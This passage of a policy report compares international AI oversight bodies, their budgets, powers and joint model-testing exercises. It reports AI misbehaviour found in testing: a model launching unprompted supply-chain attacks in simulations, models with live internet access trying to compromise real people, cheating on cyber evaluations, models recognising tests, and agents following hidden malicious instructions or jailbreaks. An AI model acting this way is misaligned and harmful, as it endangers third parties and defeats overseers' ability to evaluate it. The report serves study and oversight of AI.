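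The phrase "in line with our mandates" also applies to all four. The clause on testing has the largest practical effect, because it leaves each institute free to keep its results to itself. That may reflect legal caution more than reluctance, since an institute that has promised a developer confidentiality can't also promise nine partners a copy of everything it learns. Still, the Kenyan member of the Network has no right to British or American test results, and the text provides no way for it to complain.

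The statement doesn't mention developers, set a membership fee, create a secretariat or lay down rules for joining, voting or leaving. The heads of the institutes launched the Network themselves, without a treaty, and were able to rename it just as easily thirteen months later.

The OECD is far more formal, but it chose to issue its 2019 text on AI as a recommendation. Under its founding convention, recommendations don't bind members, while decisions normally do. The text gives the OECD no power over developers. The Global Partnership on AI has brought in more governments and experts but hasn't added such a power.

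The Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty on AI, but it has not yet taken effect. By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced from a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. A signature shows that a government intends to join. Under a treaty like this one, its obligations begin only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force.

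The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. At least four more parties must ratify. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all four ratified in mid-December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

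Even then, the convention would create no international inspector of AI models. It covers public authorities directly but lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine has chosen other measures that fit the convention's purpose. The EU will apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, so a developer in Europe will face the same regulator as before. The convention could matter more in a country that would have to pass such a law.

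### Compulsory and voluntary access

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability on the European market and fine the developer. It can also request technical access to the model, and refusal is one of the grounds for a fine. Access is therefore compulsory, which it isn't in London or Washington.

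The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore 15 million euros for a company with a turnover of up to 500 million, and 600 million for one with a turnover of 20 billion. A large developer might fear losing the European market more than the fine. The power to impose these fines is only a few months old, and a company could contest its use in court.

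UK AISI has no comparable power. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it relies on agreements with developers. A parliamentary exchange in March 2026 showed the weakness of that arrangement. A parliamentarian asked how the institute receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cited no duty to report incidents and no power to demand reports. Collaboration with developers may not be enough, because a developer may never hear that its model failed in a power station run by someone else.

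Anneliese Dodds, an MP from the governing party, asked in May whether it was time to review "our voluntary approach". According to Westminster Brief, she argued that the institute's analysis of models before release hadn't stopped Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than three million sexualised images. A minister had just described British policy as mandatory rules, for instance on illegal content, with voluntary requirements on top. Dodds's example supports stronger enforcement more clearly than compulsory testing, because a test can reveal a fault, but someone else must then have the authority to delay the release or punish the company.

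CAISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce. So a new political priority was enough to reopen the terms on which the American government tests models, and a developer whose priorities changed could presumably ask to reopen them too.

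Voluntary access has advantages. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to developers' methods and let it support their decisions about safety. A company may well be more open with a partner that can't fine it. If it shows an unfinished model to a regulator, any fault the regulator finds could later become evidence in a penalty case.

But this openness is least reliable when the tester and the company disagree. A developer that expects a bad result can offer a shorter test or a more restricted version of the model, and the institute must accept the offer or go without. Compulsory access is most useful in those cases. It could also support voluntary testing, since a developer may cooperate more willingly if it knows that a regulator could otherwise demand the same information.

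### The British accounts

UK AISI has the clearest published figures. DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. This is a cut of 9 per cent followed by a freeze, while DSIT's overall research budget will grow faster than inflation. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT says the allocation is enough to maintain current operations, but maintaining current operations may be too little if each new generation of models takes more computing power and staff time to test.

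The institute's website still lists its funding as £66 million a year, along with more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Narayan told Parliament about a separate pool of up to £27 million from a funding consortium, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Adding these sums together would be a mistake, since some of the grant money may come from the institute's budget and some from its partners.

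The institute's website lists "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing power. That figure is the value of public supercomputing programmes, and the institute doesn't spend it. Other researchers use the same machines, but the institute's work can go ahead of theirs. The hours of computing it actually gets would be a better measure of its capacity, but the website doesn't give them.

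By the end of March 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report and accounts (2026). This count excludes its policy, operations and strategy staff. The report also states that the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers, which confirms that its access depends on their consent.

### The American accounts

CAISI's budget is much smaller and harder to determine. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million of support through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Congress thus set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but left officials free to spend less than $10 million on CAISI.

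NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing base at $11 million and asks for $16 million more, a total of $27 million. About $11 million of the increase, separate from the existing base, would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) also gives a total of $27 million but calls the new testing money a "base".

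NIST's own figures differ slightly. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed CAISI's funding rising to $28 million, which probably includes nearly $1 million of inflation adjustments that the budget submission counts separately under NIST's AI programme. Outside estimates differ more from the official figures. IFP, an American think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work that the President's AI Action Plan gives it. IFP was arguing for more money, so its estimate of the need is partly advocacy, but the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

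The request would add 34 positions, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber work. NIST counts them as 25 full-time equivalents because it expects them to be vacant for about a quarter of the first year while it recruits. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, equipment and utilities.

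NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, it expects to publish eight rapid testing and evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without the increase, it expects to publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. One report can cover several tests, but CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so these targets suggest that much of the work will stay unpublished even if Congress grants the full increase.

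In June 2026 the request was still before Congress, so the money was not guaranteed. At the end of September, NIST listed both the team that assesses frontier models and the one that manages agreements with developers as "not hiring at this time". The teams may have been full or waiting for a budget.

### Comparing the bodies

The table sets out powers, money and staff as far as official documents establish them. "Not checked" means that official information may well exist.

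| Body | What it may demand of developers | Money | Technical staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Nothing | No separate figure; existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | 40 expert members; no secretariat figure in the resolution or FAQ | Absent |
| The Network | Nothing | No budget in its mission statement | No staff of its own in its mission statement | Absent; some members have their own |
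| OECD AI unit | Nothing under the AI recommendation | Not checked | Not checked | Absent under the recommendation |
| EU AI Office | Through the Commission: access for evaluation, market restrictions, fines | Not checked | Not checked | Compulsory |
| UK AISI | Nothing; it works by agreement | £60 million planned for 2026/27 | More than 100 (March 2026) | Voluntary |
| CAISI | Nothing; it works by agreement | $11 million base; $27 million requested for 2027 | No separate figure; 93 positions in all NIST's AI work in 2026 | Voluntary |
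| Canadian, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes | Nothing under the Network's statement; national law not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

None of the amounts in the money column is a record of actual spending. Britain's £60 million is a plan, and DSIT warns that such figures are a guide and may not match what it eventually spends. CAISI's $11 million is the starting point for its next budget, and the $27 million is what the administration wants. The amounts also cover different periods, because Britain's financial year begins in April and the American one in October.

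The budgets also cover different things. UK AISI can use public supercomputers paid for from other budgets, so its £60 million understates the resources behind its tests. CAISI's $11 million also understates the American effort, because CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST, which writes guidelines and standards with it. A budget for the EU AI Office would have to cover the supervision of companies, which neither institute does. Dividing any of these sums by the number of models tested would therefore give an almost meaningless cost per test.

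Accounting differences cannot fully explain the budget gap between Britain and the United States. Even if a pound were worth only a dollar, UK AISI's planned budget would be more than five times CAISI's base budget and more than twice its requested budget. The staff figures are not comparable, because the British figure covers technical staff at one institute, while NIST's 93 positions include AI work outside CAISI and may include administrators. Some of those positions may also be vacant, and the same programme had 82 full-time equivalents.

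Voluntary access varies widely. One developer might hand over a model without its safeguards a month before release, while another might offer the public version for an afternoon. The Commission's new power to evaluate models makes access compulsory, but using that power well takes engineers who can tell whether a developer has shown them the model at its most capable. A body that can demand access but has too few such engineers could learn less than a well-staffed institute that has to ask.

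The table also omits the developers, who test their own models before anyone else sees them, using their own staff and computers. No founding text requires them to publish what this testing costs.

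## Testing records: who evaluates frontier models

The Network's members tested models together three times between October 2024 and July 2025. They were mainly studying how to test, and mostly used open-weight models, which they could run without a developer's permission. Individual institutes tested unreleased models under agreements with their developers.

### Same model, different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, and MMMLU covers fourteen languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation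 Models*, the institutes knew the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they only needed a way to compare their methods.

For the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's team still measured 89.9 per cent, against 96.4 for the Americans. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answer and the way their software extracted the final number from it. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

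| Institute | Mathematics, correct answers (%) | Reading, F1 score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

F1 combines precision (P), the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the correct answer has two words and the model gives both plus two extra words, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the table's scale.

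The American team, which had spent longer refining its instructions, recorded a reading score more than nine points higher than the British team's. Both figures are valid, since basic instructions show roughly what a casual user would get and refined ones show what a determined user could get. But if a law had set the pass mark at 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. The margins of error in the table are all below one point, but they leave out differences between the teams' methods.

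Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave it worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members produced more than 6,000 new translations for the exercise, in languages including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

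A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Each institute then reviewed the answers in one to three languages, and the human verdict counted where reviewers disagreed with the model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptability rates of 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in languages other than English, and those against jailbreaking were the weakest. The scores are anonymous, so a ministry couldn't use them to choose between the two models.

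The judge and the human reviewers disagreed about 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and about 15 per cent in Telugu. Both figures are larger than the 11.4-point gap between the models. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

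Some translated prompts no longer tested what they were meant to. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so using it there would not have been infringement.

Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. UK AISI ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and on about 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, repeating every test ten times. Members avoided the investigation the pilot had required by agreeing on their prompts beforehand and using the same software, Inspect, which UK AISI had developed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives the number of runs in this strand but no scores.

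Researchers outside the institutes did some of the work. Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and smaller organisations such as the Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The first two exercises could hardly have changed a release decision, because the developers had already published the weights. In Paris, the Network also warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

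### Why an agent fails

The third exercise dealt with agents. Nine members took part, and the Network published the results in July 2025. The United States was not listed as a participant, although its institute had been the Network's designated chair at the launch (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). However, some of the cyber tests used software that CAISI had written.

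Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, for 2,808 runs, and simulated the tools to avoid causing real harm. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but the agent came across a hidden malicious instruction or needed to ask for more information to act safely. Two judge models and human reviewers marked each run as a pass or a fail.

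*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the larger agent and 23 per cent for the smaller one. The two judges did worse than in the earlier exercise, although the tasks and models were different. The better judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language.

An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. Incompetence could also hide a danger. Canadian reviewers found that the agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but only partly finished them, and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret.

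A further problem is that in at least seven of the English runs, the agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. One invented a false identity as asked, then cautioned the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Testers can't easily tell whether an agent like that would refuse the same request if it believed the consequences were real.

UK AISI led the cyber strand and ran it with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office. Colleagues from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers gave two open models 119 tasks, tried each task ten times, and varied one setting at a time. Unlike in the pilot, most changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate, but the report identifies that model as Model E in its statistical analysis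 and as Model F in its closing recommendations.

On the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results across repeated attempts on 39 of 79 tasks, and the other on 45. A single run would have made many of these tasks look either solved or impossible. The analysts also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, so the testers' mistakes may have caused some of the failures.

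The exercise showed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, jointly evaluated that risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published the evaluation in June.

The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 addresses several problems that members had encountered. It covers debugging, how to elicit a model's full ability, and the settings and scoring criteria that had made American and Singaporean scores differ in 2024. AISI says the document complements existing NIST guidance. Canada's institute has separately argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test material and details of successful jailbreaks. The Network has no authority over outside evaluators, so they can ignore this advice.

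### Britain's tests of new models

In late 2024, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. By 2026, the British institute was using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the range had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so UK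 AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

A success rate of 3 in 10 is more worrying than it looks, because an attacker who can retry without being caught needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, that is 97 per cent.

In May, a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By itself, that is weak evidence of improvement. Nine of the twenty attempts in the two tests succeeded, and if the versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger because the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling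 Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

The difference between versions caused confusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that some evaluators tested the weaker early version, while participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release programme, received the stronger one. UK AISI's first result therefore probably understated what those participants could do with the model. Outside testers can examine only the version the developer provides, which the developer may later improve.

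UK AISI's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but UK AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to be a basis for ranking models.

UK AISI also studies whether models launch attacks without being asked. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks targeted the software supply chain, meaning code that other people's programs rely on.

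OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. In Astra's system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, OpenAI described it as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

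Both findings can be right, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one particular situation. OpenAI drew its tasks from its employees' coding work, where serious misconduct was rare for both models, while UK AISI measured one kind of attack in a simulation built to study it. Someone who saw only OpenAI's count would have underestimated the risk of supply-chain attacks, and someone who saw only UK AISI's finding might have expected them in everyday use.

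It is harder to tell whether the British findings affected the release. UK AISI published its report more than three weeks after the system card appeared on 3 September, although it may have told OpenAI its results earlier. OpenAI says that preparing Astra for release required stronger protections against unauthorised actions, but it could have added them for other reasons, including its own tests.

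### CAISI, METR and private testers

In 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). The government agreed on the terms with each company, and other countries had no say in them, even though their citizens would use the models.

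With open-weight models, CAISI can choose what to test and when. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. CAISI has an interest in publishing comparisons that favour American companies, but UK AISI's involvement makes this result easier to trust.

In another study, UK AISI found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A government without access to unreleased models could test open ones instead, but it would learn about new dangers months later.

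METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI calculated from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included. Doubling every 4.2 months amounts to about a sevenfold increase in a year.

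UK AISI applies the same method to cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. METR and UK AISI used different tasks, so their agreement on a doubling time of between four and five months is a good reason to believe that progress was fast. It is less useful for predicting the next model's performance, because the newest models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. UK AISI had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

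METR has no legal power to obtain a model. It can test a public model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's permission to test one on restricted release, such as Mythos Preview.

Developers also invite private companies to test their models. Irregular, a security company, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks, including attacks on current commercial software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* credits OpenAI's commitment to testing for the depth of the evaluation. The credit may be deserved, but it also shows how much the quality of an outside test depends on the developer whose model is being tested.

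### How access shapes the record

The terms of voluntary access can change a test result as much as the settings did in the 2024 pilot. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes UK AISI as saying that it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers", the filters that detect cyber abuse, for its cyber tests. Evaluators would still need to test the model with those filters on to learn what an ordinary customer could get from it.

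Testers also face a conflict between realism and safety. A simulation without internet access may miss what a model would do in the real world. But when UK AISI gave models live internet access in July 2026, two of them tried to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Test results also depend on the limit a tester sets on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the third joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, but the newer Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. A tester who had relied on the earlier result to set a low limit for Mythos Preview would have badly underestimated it, and an institute with little money may have no choice but to set one.

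High scores can mislead too, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can catch this by reading the record of each step, but that takes skilled people, and a published score doesn't show whether anyone did it.

UK AISI's regular publications can make its share of the world's testing look larger than it is. Developers probably run many more tests than any institute, since they can examine every version of a model during training, and they decide which results to release. A count of published tests therefore shows who contributes to public knowledge, not necessarily who does most of the testing.

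The participants in the three joint exercises did not include any UN body, the OECD or the Council of Europe, though any of these may have tested models elsewhere. The European Commission was the only participant with a treaty-based mandate. Its AI Office was one of the three Network members that ran the cyber tests on agents, using open models, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This was a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models.

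## Scientific reports: who writes and staffs them

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, helps lead both main international assessments of AI science. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began at a summit in 2023, and co-chairs the UN Panel. Like the Panel, the Safety Report assesses existing research and doesn't test models, so the two differ mainly in who appoints their experts and who receives their work.

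### A report from a summit

The 30 governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it and housed the secretariat in what is now UK AISI, as DSIT explained to a parliamentary committee. The UK government (2025) later agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home.

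The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists nine secretariat staff from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British Crown owns its copyright.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the editorial rules for the first edition. Each participating government could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts. Bengio made the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording, so governments couldn't block the text. A nominee who still disagreed at the end could have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

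More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Eighteen companies took part in that review, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies could correct mistakes about their own models and press for gentler wording, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

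The printed list of nominating governments includes 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on the list but the United States isn't, although the wording allows for nominees that the list doesn't show.

Britain planned two versions of the report for 2024. The UK government published an interim version that May, but the full report was delayed until January 2025. An encyclopedia entry, *International AI Safety Report*, records a "Key Update" in October 2025, and the second edition followed in February 2026. The longest gap between publications has been about nine months.

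### A panel appointed by vote

The UN chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

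Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) transcribes the June 2026 session in which they explained the Panel's methods to the General Assembly. The members formed seven working groups, one for each domain of the report, and each member ranked the groups they wanted to join. Any member could read another group's drafts and sit in on its meetings. The whole Panel met weekly, and a smaller editorial group with volunteers from every working group made urgent decisions about the text.

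The members met in person for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 meetings online. They postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after the preliminary report. The Safety Report had no UN resolution behind it, but its editorial rules were in writing from the start and it had a fuller outside review.

Governments disagreed about how much distance to keep from the Panel. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide its administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel that might carry political influence. Governments agreed much more widely that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies, though Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for big American ones.

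States also wanted to protect the Panel from rivalry among UN agencies. Oweke says some agencies had given governments advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore meant to limit the UN to administration and logistics, with no say in the Panel's procedures or the content of its reports.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 21 staff. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, belong to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, although by Oweke's account states had been unwilling to leave the secretariat to that office. Another nine are rapporteurs from five other UN bodies. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped with drafting and editing. To protect the Panel's independence, they answered to its members on content and to the university only on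 administrative matters.

The Assembly had told the UN to support the Panel from existing resources, but the secretariat says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without its donors. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Bengio asked the Assembly for more money so that the members could meet in person again.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) says that developed countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the Global South. The Safety Report's secretariat depends on even fewer backers, one government and one Canadian institute.

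### Two answers on safeguards

Both groups considered how far governments can rely on the safeguards that developers build into their models.

| Issue | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still fairly often | Even developers of closed models can't yet limit misuse well enough |
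| Control of agents | Current systems lack the abilities to escape human control, but are improving in relevant areas | Science can't guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and there is growing evidence that some don't |
| Testing before release | Harder than a year earlier, because more models can tell a test from real use | Models may recognise tests, and assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill |
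| Possible remedies | Several safeguards in layers | Independent assessment, and monitoring after release |

The two answers on control are compatible, because Bengio and colleagues describe what today's models can do, while the Panel describes how little anyone can guarantee about their behaviour. A minister who read only the UN text would still be more worried than one who read only the report by Bengio and colleagues.

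The Safety Report supports its answers in much more detail than the Panel's report. It lists the strengths and weaknesses of each safeguard method. Content filters, for example, are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. The Safety Report cites more than a thousand works, while the Panel's report cites 386. The Panel's statements are shorter and blunter, and some have no source. For example, a table in the Panel's report calls the ability of closed-model developers to limit misuse "maximum but currently insufficient" without giving a reference.

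The Panel has newer evidence than Bengio and colleagues, who considered only work published before December 2025. It could discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The later date may explain some of the difference in tone.

But the Panel's account of what Mythos Preview can do cites Anthropic's announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model to find flaws in the Firefox browser. Both sources were written by people with access to the model. Elsewhere the Panel objects to this situation, though its UN mandate gave it no way around it. It says that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

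The Safety Report reviews research and also presents scenarios for 2030 from the OECD and forecasts that its team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. The OECD, an umbrella body, thus supplied part of a report that a summit had commissioned.

The Panel also cites the Safety Report itself in at least seven places. These include the statement about developers' goodwill and the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. The United Nations (2026) presented this dilemma as the central challenge for decision-makers when it announced the Panel's report, but Bengio and colleagues had already built their own report around it. The Panel's bibliography lists the Safety Report twice, under different numbers, which suggests haste.

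The two groups also share people. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the Panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Bengio has a leading role in both. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent confirmation of a finding.

### What the UN's mandate added

The Panel's clearest addition is a wider range of authors. Most of the Safety Report's writers work at institutions in North America and Europe, and many of the other participating countries contribute only through an adviser who comments on drafts. The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and eight are African. Russia, Iran and Pakistan each have a national on the Panel but aren't among the Safety Report's nominating governments.

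This range may have affected what the Panel chose to write about. The Panel's report, like the Network's joint tests, finds that models are less safe in some languages other than English. It adds that existing safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa. It also describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Bengio and colleagues mention that models do worse in less common languages, but the Panel makes the subject one of its main findings.

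The mandate also brought a larger audience. The UN sent the report to every government on the day it was published, as Guterres noted at the launch. Governments could question the co-chairs in the Assembly, where Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries that Oweke used to represent. Fudan University argues that a common body of evidence lets more countries join the discussion, including those short of computing power and expertise. Those countries will find it harder to act on the evidence than to discuss it. The Panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

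Government support for these reports does not amount to endorsement of their findings. The Assembly appointed the authors but didn't approve their text, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. The authors themselves affirm only broad agreement with it. The Safety Report has a similar disclaimer about the governments that supported it. Governments do approve the summaries for policymakers from the UN's climate panel, which makes those findings harder for them to disown later.

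At the launch, Secretary-General Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations (2026). The Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, so he made the political demand himself.

Requiring 40 people to agree on the UN version could make it bland. Ressa conceded to the Assembly that consensus pushes a text towards the centre, and told governments to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". On safeguards, at least, the UN report was no milder than the one on which a single chair had the last word. This is only one comparison, and because Bengio led both groups, it can't show how the Panel would do under different leadership.

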